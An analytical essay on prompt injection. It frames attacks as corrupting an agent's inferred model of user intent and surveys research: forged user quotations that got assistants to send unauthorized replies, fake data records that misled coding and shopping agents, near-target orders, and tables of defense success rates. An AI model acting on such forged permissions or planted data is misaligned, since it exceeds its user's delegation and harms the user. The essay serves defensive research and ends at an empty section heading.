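# Prompt injection as an attack on an agent's beliefs about what its user wants

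## How does an agent work out what its user wants, and how can an outsider interfere?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person. It may read their mail, search the web, edit their files or buy things with their card. Most current agents run on large language models, which take in text and produce text. Some of the text they produce operates other software. The person an agent acts for is its *principal*, economists' term for an employer who hires someone to act in the employer's interest. When an agent has only one principal, we can call that person "the user".

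Prompt injection is an attack on such agents. An outsider plants text in material that the agent is going to read, a web page or an email for instance, in order to change what the agent does. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes it as instructions in external content that try to make the model do something the user did not ask for. It adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly look like social engineering, the trade of confidence tricksters, and less like crude commands to override a program. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* puts the weight on the third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model. (Users can also attack a model through their own messages. That is "direct" prompt injection, and a different problem.)

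Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize their mail, and the assistant can also send mail. One message asks for confirmation of a routine matter. Further down the thread, its sender has inserted a fake earlier reply from the user, which mentions that the assistant is authorized to send confirmations.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tried attacks of this kind on current models. In one scenario the user, Michelle, wanted only a summary of human-resources emails about training. At first, the attack email only claimed that a colleague had cleared her assistant to reply. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, treated this as a third party's unverified claim and sent nothing. An attacking program then rewrote the email so that the permission was in a forged message from Michelle. This time the model described the permission as something Michelle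 had "explicitly stated" and sent the reply.

The model was wrong about who wrote a sentence, and from that mistake it drew a reasonable conclusion about what Michelle wanted. The way an agent forms a view of its user's wishes helps explain why the conclusion was reasonable and why that is a problem.

### Inferring a goal

A user's intent is what they want done, including limits they have not stated. An agent never observes this intent directly, and developers expect it to infer what the user wants from a short request, perhaps some history, and whatever it finds while working. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks the model to look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want. For example, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from,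 and one who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its argument rewritten. OpenAI likewise expects its agents to fill in the details of underspecified instructions themselves, while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

The standard account of how to do this well is Bayes' rule. Write $g$ for a possible intent and $e$ for the evidence:

$$P(g \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(e \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

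$P(g)$ is the prior, the probability the agent gives to the intent $g$ before it sees the evidence $e$. $P(e \mid g)$ is the likelihood, the probability of this evidence if the user did want $g$. The rule combines them to give the posterior, $P(g \mid e)$. In what follows, an agent's "belief" about its user means this posterior distribution. No one enters these probabilities into a commercial email assistant, and a language model need not compute anything like them. The rule is a standard for what a good reader of the evidence would conclude.

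The likelihood is the hard part, because it requires a theory of how people behave given what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) studies this problem in its purest form. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it in 2000 as the task of determining, from measurements of someone's behavior over time, the reward function that person is optimizing. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or course of action, with higher numbers for better ones. Early versions of IRL assumed that the person acts optimally. A single wrong turn by a real person violates this assumption, because no sensible reward function makes the wrong turn optimal.

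So researchers usually assume something weaker, namely that people choose better options more often. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the usual form. If $r(c)$ is the reward of option $c$, the person picks it with probability

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 0. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random. They pick the better option about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 95% at $\beta = 3$, and this approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows. This "Boltzmann rational" model is still widely used, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to tune language models on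 people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out that this method uses the same formula, normally with one fixed $\beta$ for everybody.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that the model's noise cannot account for all the ways people fall short of the optimum. People also err systematically in particular directions, which a single $\beta$ cannot represent.

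The formula is useful here because it covers many kinds of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues show that many things a person does can count as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody laid the options out. A person who switches a robot off could have let it run, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do was bad. Similarly, if a person says "Do not go into the water" when they could have said "Stay where you are", they presumably want the robot to go somewhere. The agent can therefore treat demonstrations, corrections and sentences as the same kind of evidence, and it can multiply their likelihoods together if the signals are independent given the reward.

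Every factor in that product is a choice by the principal, so the formula has no term for a signal from anyone else. This is harmless for a robot in a laboratory with one researcher, but not for an agent that reads an inbox, where other people can send it messages.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that explicitly applies Bayes' rule to infer a person's goal. It starts with equal probability on every goal and updates on the person's movements and words, using a language model to estimate how likely a given plan is to produce a given sentence. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. This lets it handle vague requests. If the person asks for "the red key" and there are several, it uses their route to work out which one they need. Even without an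 attacker, an agent can get this kind of inference wrong by losing track of who did what.

But the designers had to exclude the assistant's own behavior from the evidence. An assistant that treats its own actions as part of the person's plan may observe that it has been standing still and conclude that the person has a goal that requires no help. The designers therefore made the assistant update only on what the human did. This works because the program can always distinguish its own moves from the human's. An agent reading a quoted reply in an email can't be sure who wrote it.

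### The assistance game

IRL on its own describes an observer. An assistant has to act as well, and for the person's benefit. If a robot learns from someone's behavior in the morning that coffee is rewarding, it should bring them coffee, and should not start wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this into a model that now usually goes by the name of *assistance game*. It has these parts:

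- a set of states the world can be in, and a rule for how the state changes when the players act;
- two players, a human (the principal) and a robot (the agent), each with a set of actions;
- a reward function that depends on the state, on both players' actions and on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the human cares about;
- a probability distribution, known to both players, from which chance draws the starting state and $\theta$;
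- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

Both players receive the same reward, and only the human sees $\theta$. The robot therefore has every reason to find out what the human wants, and the human has every reason to show it, sometimes by acting less efficiently than they would alone. (Games in which some player has other aims come out very differently.)

The most important result for prompt injection is Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which both players' behavior depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over $\theta$. The robot can discard its past observations as long as it keeps the posterior.

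In one of their examples, a human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. After watching the human make two items, the robot can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Its best choice depends only on its average estimate of $\theta$. It should make paperclips if the estimate is above 5/9, staples if it is below 4/9, and the mixed batch in between. If the true value is 0.1, 90 staples are worth 81 to this person and 90 paperclips are worth 9. But if an outsider can push the robot's estimate from 0.1 to 0.6, the robot will make the paperclips. The outsider can do this without changing the robot's commitment to serving the human or its decision rule, which is still right for the belief it holds.

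### An instruction is evidence of intent

An explicit instruction such as "summarize" may not settle what the user wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that an explicit objective is only evidence of what its author wants, and that the reader has to interpret it in the setting the author had in mind.

In their example an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. It does not occur to her that there might be lava. Out in the world there is lava, and her reward function says nothing sensible about it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in. The alternative is to ask which true rewards could have led her to write this function. They model her with the noisy-choice formula again:

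$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward she wrote down, $r^*$ is the one she really has, $\tilde M$ is the environment she was thinking of, and $\xi$ is the path the robot takes there if it follows $\tilde r$. A stated reward is more likely the better the behavior it produces in $\tilde M$, as judged by $r^*$. Since that environment had no lava, a reward that punishes lava severely fits what she wrote just as well as one that ignores it, so the robot remains uncertain whether lava is bad. The researchers combined this with planning for the worst plausible reward, and in simulated grid worlds the robot steered around the lava much more often than one that read the reward literally. It did less well when it saw the terrain only through a classifier that could mislabel lava as the target. The researchers acknowledge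 the drawback that such a cautious robot would also steer around an unexpected pot of gold.

Instructions in ordinary language fit the same scheme. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models a speaker who chooses words based on how they will make the listener behave. In its simulations, speakers who consider only the present situation tend to name an action, while those who consider many future situations describe what is good and bad. A listener who knows which kind of speaker this is can learn more than the words literally convey, but one who mistakes a remark about the present case for general guidance does worse than one who reads it literally.

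The request to summarize the mail is an instruction of the first kind. The user made it with an ordinary inbox in mind, not a thread that contains a grant of permission, so it gives almost no information about how to handle such a thread, much as the engineer's reward gave none about lava. An agent that reasons as in inverse reward design would be unsure whether the user wants confirmations sent, and a cautious one would not send them.

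An agent that is unsure what its user wants is also open to further evidence, and the quoted reply looks like exactly the evidence it lacks. The approximation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for their posterior illustrates the danger. In it, $\beta$ acts as a count of demonstrations, so the more competent the robot takes the designer to be, the more demonstrations it treats her as having given. Similarly, an agent that rightly trusts its user to mean what they write will give great weight to one sentence from them. If it mistakes a forger's sentence for the user's, it will give that sentence the same weight.

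### The quoted permission in numbers

The following figures are invented, but not outlandish. Say that 5% of users who ask for a summary have also authorized the assistant to send routine replies. That is the prior, 0.05. If a user has given the authorization, the chance that a thread like this one quotes them saying so is 0.2. If they have not, it is 0.002, since people do occasionally write such a thing as a joke, or about some other errand. An agent that takes the quotation as genuine computes

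$$P(\text{authorized} \mid \text{quote}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.002} = \frac{0.0100}{0.0119} \approx 0.84$$

One sentence has raised the agent's probability of authorization from 5% to 84%. The odds of authorization started at 1 to 19. The quotation is a hundred times more likely with authorization than without it, so it raises them to 100 to 19.

Whether the agent now sends the confirmation depends on how bad each mistake would be. At the start, sending made sense only if a missing confirmation was more than 19 times as bad as an unauthorized one. Now it makes sense unless an unauthorized confirmation is more than about 5 times as bad as a missing one. Many users would probably not consider an unauthorized confirmation that much worse if it were routine, and an agent that knew this would send it.

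A forger can add a second quotation to the same thread in a few seconds. If the agent treats it as independent of the first and as equally strong evidence, the odds rise by another factor of 100, and the posterior passes 0.998.

The arithmetic is correct, but 0.002 is the wrong probability to use. It measures how likely the user is to write such words without having authorized anything, and the user's own habits keep it low. The agent found the words in an email from someone else, so it needs the probability that such words would appear in the email when the user has authorized nothing. Anyone who knows the user's address can raise that probability by sending an email. How far the answer should fall depends on how often people forge such messages.

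Askell and colleagues tell Claude to treat any instruction inside a shared email as information, not as a command. This is sound advice, and it may be enough against an email that contains only instructions. But the quoted reply contains no instructions, only information that can change the assistant's beliefs about what its user wants.

### Four ways to corrupt the belief

An agent can be wrong about what its user wants because the user misreports it. An outsider can also cause the error by forging the user's words, giving the agent false information about facts the request depends on, or influencing the user directly. The discussion below deals mainly with forged words and false information, because in those cases the outsider deceives the agent itself.

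Misreporting is the case that preference learning has studied most. The engineer who forgot about lava and King Midas both misreported their wishes. Horter and colleagues study stated preferences that reflect cognitive biases, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it. They have a language model estimate how likely each judgment is to be biased, and lower $\beta$ for the suspicious ones so that these count for less. In their tests, this produced a model that preferred unbiased answers more often, even when biased judgments in the training data outnumbered sound ones by three to one. Detection is easier in this setting because people who misjudge a probability are not trying to evade the detector, whereas a forger will write the sentence that looks most reliable. Lowering $\beta$ for every statement would reduce the forgery's influence, but it would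 also make the agent discount what its user actually says.

In a forgery, the agent believes the principal said something they did not say. The quoted permission is a clear example. Even a perfectly accurate likelihood model of the user can mislead the agent here, because the agent is applying it to someone else's writing.

An outsider can mislead an agent with false facts without changing or forging the user's words. Suppose the user says, "Refund the travel claims that the department head has approved," and a claim arrives with a line saying that the department head has approved it, an example that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use. If the line is false and the agent believes it, the agent still understands the user's general wish but is wrong about which claims to refund. The agent cannot ignore such lines, because the user's request depends on them and most of them may be true. The boundary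 between false facts and forgery is not sharp. Michelle's attacker presented the same permission first as something a colleague had said and then as something Michelle had written, and only the forgery worked.

An outsider who influences the user does not need to deceive the agent. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the AI assistant. If such an email fools the user, they may sincerely tell the assistant to pay a fraudulent invoice. The agent is then correct that the user currently wants the invoice paid, and a check on who wrote the request will find nothing wrong.

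## Does prompt injection give orders, or change what the agent thinks the user wants?

The assistant replied for Michelle because it believed a sentence in which she seemed to allow such replies, not because it was ordered to. Most research on prompt injection starts instead with cases where the attacker hides an order in material the agent should only read, and the agent carries it out.

The older view, that prompt injection gives the agent orders, and the newer view, that it changes what the agent thinks the user wants, each fit some attacks. Current models are good at ignoring planted orders unrelated to the user's task. They do much worse when the order looks like part of the task or when the planted text contains no order. The older view has trouble explaining these cases, but the newer one does not explain all of them either.

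### Orders hidden in data

The older view of prompt injection comes from computer security. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the database may run part of that text as code. Programmers prevent this by keeping code and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one long text, and any part can influence what it does next.

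*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, gives the standard account of prompt injection. An agent's input consists of the developer's instructions, the user's message, and data such as emails, web pages and tool outputs. The model should follow the developer and the user, and treat the data only as data. An injection is text from an attacker that the model instead treats as an instruction with high authority. In the survey's ranking, compiled from AI companies' documents, developers outrank users, and web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs have no authority.

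Researchers have built filters and training methods on this view. Filters such as Meta's Prompt Guard classify incoming text before it reaches the agent and reject whatever resembles an injection. The training methods change the agent's model. StruQ uses reserved markers to divide a prompt into instructions and data, and trains the model to prioritize the instructions. SecAlign trains the model to prefer the desirable answer in pairs of desirable and undesirable ones.

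Models now resist plain orders well. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 against 935 planted instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, banking, travel planning and office chat. With no defense beyond the model's own training, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 0.2% of attempts. These were stock attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the target should do better.

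A model can pass such a test without learning to tell instructions from data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for simpler rules that defended models might be following. They gave Llama 3 and Mistral, with and without StruQ or SecAlign training, two harmless exam questions in a single prompt. Without the training, Llama 3 refused 4% of second questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With StruQ, it refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones. Planted instructions often come late in the prompts used for this training, so the models had apparently learned to refuse whatever comes late.

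The shortcut does well on attacks because an injection tends to look like an unrelated task at the end of a prompt. But it also means that a user who asks two questions will often get only one answer.

Filters also rely on shortcuts, and some depend much more than others on words that are common in attacks. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 58.5% of a set of harmless prompts that contained such words. This comparison overstates the effect of the words, because the two sets also differ in other ways. When Li and colleagues removed the words from the second set, Lakera Guard still rejected 47.7% of the prompts. For another filter, ProtectAI v2, removing them lowered the rate from 53.9% to 23.8%.

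### When is an instruction an attack?

Better training data might fix these shortcuts, but not the deeper problem that it may be impossible to tell from the text alone whether something is an attack.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is just part of the document's content if the user asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. In one of the real cases the paper describes, researchers had Claude follow the setup instructions in a PDF, and one of the steps was malicious.

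*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) concludes that every indirect injection involves a prompt inside external data, but not every such prompt is an injection. If a defense ignores the user's purpose, blocking all outside instructions prevents legitimate work, while allowing them all lets injections through. A real filter will fall somewhere in between, but adjusting its strictness only trades one error for the other.

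### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take their alternative from the theory of privacy. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed that privacy is a matter of *contextual integrity*: whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, and cannot be read off from the information itself. A patient may tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor may not pass the same facts to the patient's employer. Nissenbaum describes a flow by five parameters, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an agent's actions. In Michelle's case they would be roughly these:

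- The *sender* is whoever made the request. This was a correspondent writing about training, though the forged message made it look as if Michelle had spoken.
- The *receiver* gets the result of the action, here the same correspondent.
- The *subject* is the person whose data or interests are at stake, here Michelle.
- The *information type* becomes the type of action, here sending a confirmation.
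- The *transmission principle* is the authority for the action. For an agent this is the user's *delegation*, the scope of action the user has authorized. Michelle's covered a summary and nothing more.

On this account, an attacker supplies a false value for one of the five parameters, one that would make the action appropriate if it were true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reinterpret older attacks this way. An attacker who disguises text as a system message gives a false sender, and one who tells the agent to ignore earlier instructions claims authority they lack. An attacker can also leave all five parameters accurate and argue that the action would serve the user's interests.

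With five parameters to choose from, one can describe almost any attack as a false value for one of them, so the theory's fit with known attacks is not much evidence for it. Stronger evidence would have to come from the theory's predictions.

Contextual integrity is also broader than a theory of intent. A user may sincerely want the assistant to pass on a colleague's medical details, and an agent that correctly understands this must still consider the colleague. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacks mostly concern what the user has authorized. Under both accounts, those attacks corrupt the agent's posterior over what the user wants.

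### The paired emails

To test their view, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of professional emails. The emails in each pair are identical except for one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. One version says that company rules have already authorized the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgments. The neutral version says that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains the vocabulary of a typical injection.

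The researchers paired each email with two user requests. The restrictive request asks only for something like a summary, so the assistant should not send anything, while the permissive request asks it to send a reply. They tested Llama-3.3-70B and Meta SecAlign, a version of the same model trained with SecAlign. The table gives the share of cases in which each model sent an email.

| User's request | Email | Correct rate | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta SecAlign |
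|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Neutral | 0% | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | Claims permission | 0% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies allowed | Neutral | about 100% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies allowed | Claims permission | about 100% | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim of permission hardly mattered. When the user wanted only a summary, it raised the send rate by about 4 points in Llama and 3 in Meta SecAlign. Llama already sent a reply half of the time when the email claimed no permission at all. So the experiment is weak evidence that false context misleads agents, and much better evidence that these two models misjudge the limits of an ordinary request. (In further tests without an attacker, newer models also overstepped when they had little history with the user or met two requests in one thread.)

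Surprisingly, the model with security training did worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training suppressed reactions to the typical form of an injection, or that it was designed for a simpler setting in which the model should never act on an outside message. Their system prompt allowed the model to act on such messages when appropriate. They compared only one model with one descendant, so the result does not show that such training generally has this effect.

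The researchers also tested the same two models on 4,300 injections that people had written for LLMail-Inject, a public competition. Neither model sent anything. But when asked for a summary that flagged suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta SecAlign only 54.6%. A model that has learned to ignore injected instructions without mentioning them is less useful to a user who wants them reported.

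The researchers also ran two filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails. They used AUROC to measure how well each filter separated the emails that claimed permission from the neutral ones. AUROC is the probability that a filter gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email with the claim than to a randomly chosen one without it. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5.

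That result is less damning than it looks, since nobody had trained the filters to find claims of permission. A filter with such training would probably do better. But it would also flag the true claims, because an email reads the same whether or not the user really gave permission. (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that an agent cannot avoid both kinds of error when a genuine case and an attack look identical to it.)

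### The adaptive attacks

The forged message from Michelle came from a larger test, which is better evidence for the reframing. In 150 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the attacker and wrote emails to an assistant running on the same model. The assistant's user had not authorized it to send anything. After each failed attempt, a judge reported whether the assistant had attributed the permission to the user or to the email's author, and the attacker revised the email. The attacker had three separate runs per scenario, with up to 15 attempts in each.

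The attack succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails, which had not been through this process. The attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The attacker's instructions had recommended making the permission appear to come from the user, so this change of apparent source probably contributed more to the attack's success than the later revisions.

The researchers then sent the most successful emails, unchanged, to assistants running on other models. The emails worked on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases, on GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and on GPT-5.4 in 63.3%, so they exploit a weakness found in more than one model.

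A variant of the test barred the attacker from inventing quotations or prior agreements. The attacker was allowed only to argue, for instance that the user would suffer if nobody replied. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rate on GPT-5.2 was 79.0%, but the attacker did not always keep to its rules, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the figure as a qualitative finding. For Claude at least, who appears to have given permission seems to matter more than how good the reasons are.

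The setting favored the attacker. The assistant was instructed to act without asking the user first, and the action was usually a routine confirmation. An assistant that checks before sending would have given the user a chance to notice the attack. We also can't infer much from these success rates about larger requests, such as a bank transfer, where the agent should require much better evidence that the user wants the action.

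### Planted data that contains no order

Choi and colleagues describe a different kind of attack, called *agent data injection*. A mail program gives the agent each email as a record with labeled fields. The program fills in the sender's address, so the agent can normally rely on it, but the sender can write anything in the body. The attacker writes a body that looks as if it contains a second record with a different sender. Ordinary software would still read one email because it follows exact rules about where a field ends, but a language model relies on resemblance and may read two.

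Choi and colleagues write the contrast with instruction injection as follows. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text, with $\Vert$ meaning that one text is embedded in another. In an instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

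In a data injection, it behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$$

The attack worked on real products. When a programmer asks a coding agent to apply the fix recommended by a project's maintainer, a stranger's comment can make it look as though the maintainer recommended a malicious command. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all deceived this way. They ask the user to approve such commands, but their explanation repeats the agent's mistake, so the user may well approve. On shopping pages, a planted product review could make Claude in Chrome and two other web agents click "Buy Now" when the user only asked for a summary of the reviews. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas because it labels the buttons on a page with random codes that an attacker cannot predict.

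Choi and colleagues then added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and tried them on the GPT-5.2 agent that had ignored nearly all planted instructions. Across every defense they tested, instruction injection succeeded at most 0.7% of the time. Data injection gave these results:

| Defense | What it does | Success of data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Filters incoming text | 50.0% |
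| AlignmentCheck | Has a second model check actions against the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Fixes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomized field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field's name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps outside text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by written policies | 22.2% |
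| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 data injections, though it caught about a third of the planted instructions. The researchers attribute the result for CaMeL's normal setting partly to a programming error, which they reported. CaMeL's strict setting stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defense.

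AlignmentCheck is a defense that checks whether an agent's action fits what the user requested. It let 94 of the 108 attacks through, because the actions did fit the request if the corrupted record was taken as true. It flagged the other 14 for human review, but identified the planted data as the cause in only one of them.

Strictly speaking, data injection need not change what the agent thinks the user wants. The agent knew that the programmer wanted the maintainer's fix. The attacker changed its belief about a fact on which the request depended, and so about which action would satisfy the user. In keeping with the older view, Choi and colleagues conclude that agents also need a boundary inside the data, between what a trusted program wrote and what a stranger could have written. The strict setting of CaMeL shows that such boundaries can work without any theory of the user's intent, though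 with major drawbacks. Data injection therefore refutes the idea that injections are always orders, but not the use of separation as a defense.

An attacker can also misstate what the user's task requires. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to prepare the data for a product offer. Most sessions included a memo presenting the customer's age, gender, income and occupation as required for the task, and the memos varied in urgency. In 90 sessions, the model also had an instruction limiting the use of such data, and it disclosed protected data in 40 of them. With the most explicit prohibition, it did so in 8 of 30 sessions.

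Here the task stays the same, but the memo corrupts the agent's idea of how to do it. The evidence is weak, because the study had one session for each combination of model, memo and rule, and Dong and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the memo. The stronger memos also contained orders, so it is unclear whether the models obeyed a command or believed a claim.

### Orders that stay close to the task

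*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to plain orders but changes their content. If a user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., a traditional test plants an order to print "HACKED" instead. A *near-target* injection orders the agent to write the announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. The result looks like what the user requested but gives the wrong time.

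For each legitimate task in their benchmark, NTBench, a language model proposes false or harmful answers that resemble the correct one and writes an order to produce each. Language models and people then check that the proposed answers are violations. An attack succeeds if the tested model makes the specified change when attacked but not otherwise. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on language tasks such as answering questions and summarizing documents.

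| Model | Unrelated order | Order to give a wrong answer | Order to do something harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |

Orders to give a wrong answer succeeded more often than unrelated orders for every model on all ten datasets. The same was true on two benchmarks of agents with tools, although the success criteria there differed between the types of attack. Three experts checked a sample and agreed that 87% to 98% of the targets, depending on the category, were real violations.

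These attacks are literally instructions in data. The attackers used no forged quotations or disguise, and a system message had told the models not to trust the material. The models mostly ignored the orders that were obviously out of place, although by the older view's standard they should have ignored all of the orders equally.

An agent that infers intent would behave this way. In one task, the user wants a recurring payment set up from April 1. One planted order is to start it on April 2 instead, and another is to change the user's password. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before reading either order the agent thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the user wants the later date and a 1 in 100,000 chance that they want a new password. If the agent wrongly takes each order as evidence from the user, and such an order is 100 times as likely when the user wants the thing as when they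 don't, the probability rises to 67% for the later date but only 0.1% for the new password. The agent is wrong about who wrote the order in both cases, but it acts on that mistake only when the request was already plausible.

The result may instead reflect how likely the model already was to write each answer. Gong and colleagues compared the probability Meta SecAlign assigned to each target answer with the probability it assigned to the correct one. In the median case, the gap was 53% to 74% smaller for wrong answers than for unrelated ones. A text predictor needs less of a push to write something it was already close to writing, whether or not it has any view about the user. On the older view, developers trained their models on the wrong examples. Gong and colleagues cite their own earlier method, LocalAlign, which trains on near-target attacks and improves resistance beyond the usual fixed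 ones. At least part of the difference between the two kinds of attack therefore seems to come from the training data.

### What does the newer view add?

Separating instructions from data works when the user's own message determines what the agent should do. This is usually true of summaries and translations, since the agent doesn't have to rely on the document to choose its next action. It was also true of Michelle's request, so a strict rule that emails cannot authorize anything would have protected her. But training a model to ignore commands is only a rough substitute for that rule, and the forged message contained no command to ignore.

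The rule fails when the user makes part of the decision depend on the material, as in the request to refund whatever claims the department head has approved. The developer then needs to know which statements the agent may rely on, and for what purposes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's parameters are a reasonable checklist.

The older view still explains many attacks. In all six real-world cases that Chang and colleagues analyze, the attacker planted an instruction, and in four of them that instruction was unrelated to the subject of the user's task. Some attacks use strings of characters found by an optimizer that mean nothing to a human reader. A weakness in how models process text can explain why such a string works, but a theory of how agents weigh evidence cannot, because the string is not evidence of anyone's wishes.

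Many attacks fit both views. Damianakis and Psounis labeled 4,663 attack templates, most of them from benchmarks built for the older view. Of these, 1,633 combined an order with formatting that imitates a trusted source, and 1,360 combined an order with a social reason to comply, such as a claim of authority. The attackers evidently thought an order alone might not be enough.

Two predictions follow from the newer view but not from the older one as researchers usually state it. A permission should work better when it seems to come from the user, even without any command, and an order should work better the closer it is to the user's task. The adaptive attacks support the first prediction, and NTBench supports the second. Neither result is decisive. The adaptive attacks changed the wording along with the apparent author, and orders close to the user's task require text that the model was already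 more likely to produce.

The paired emails vary the user's request and the claim of permission, but the claim always comes from the sender. A cleaner experiment would keep the requested action fixed and separately vary three things: who appears to have written the planted text, whether it is a command or a statement, and how firmly the user's request rules the action out. If agents fail because they obey commands, rewording the command as a statement should protect them, no matter who appears to have written it. If they fail because they infer what the user wants from forged evidence, the apparent author should matter more than whether the text is a command, and should matter most when the user has left the action open.

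## Why is an agent easier to mislead when the request leaves more open?

When a user asks an agent to change their address to 1234 Maple Street, the request contains everything the agent needs. If the agent also reads a letter that gives a different address, it has no reason to use that one. But when a user asks the agent to do everything on their to-do list, the agent has to get its tasks from the list, so anyone who can write to the list can change what the agent thinks its user wants.

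A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the user's request is $r$, and some text $t$ in a document calls for an action $a$. Let $d$ be the probability that the user meant to leave this matter to the document, and $q$ the probability that the text is genuine. A user who left the matter to the document wants $a$ if the text is genuine, but not if an outsider planted it. For a user who did not, only the request counts. So

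$$P(a \mid r, t) = (1-d)\,P(a \mid r) + d\,q$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent considers 95% of such documents genuine. For the stray letter, $d$ might be 0.01 and $P(a \mid r)$ close to zero, which gives about 1%. For an item on the to-do list, $d$ might be 0.99, which gives 94%. The agent trusts both documents equally, so the difference comes entirely from what the user left open.

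An agent could protect itself by assuming a lower $q$, but then it would also hesitate to follow genuine to-do lists. It can do better by noticing that $d$ varies within a single request. Someone who asks an agent to pay a bill probably means to let the bill determine the amount and the account number, but not whether the agent changes their password.

### Three classes of request

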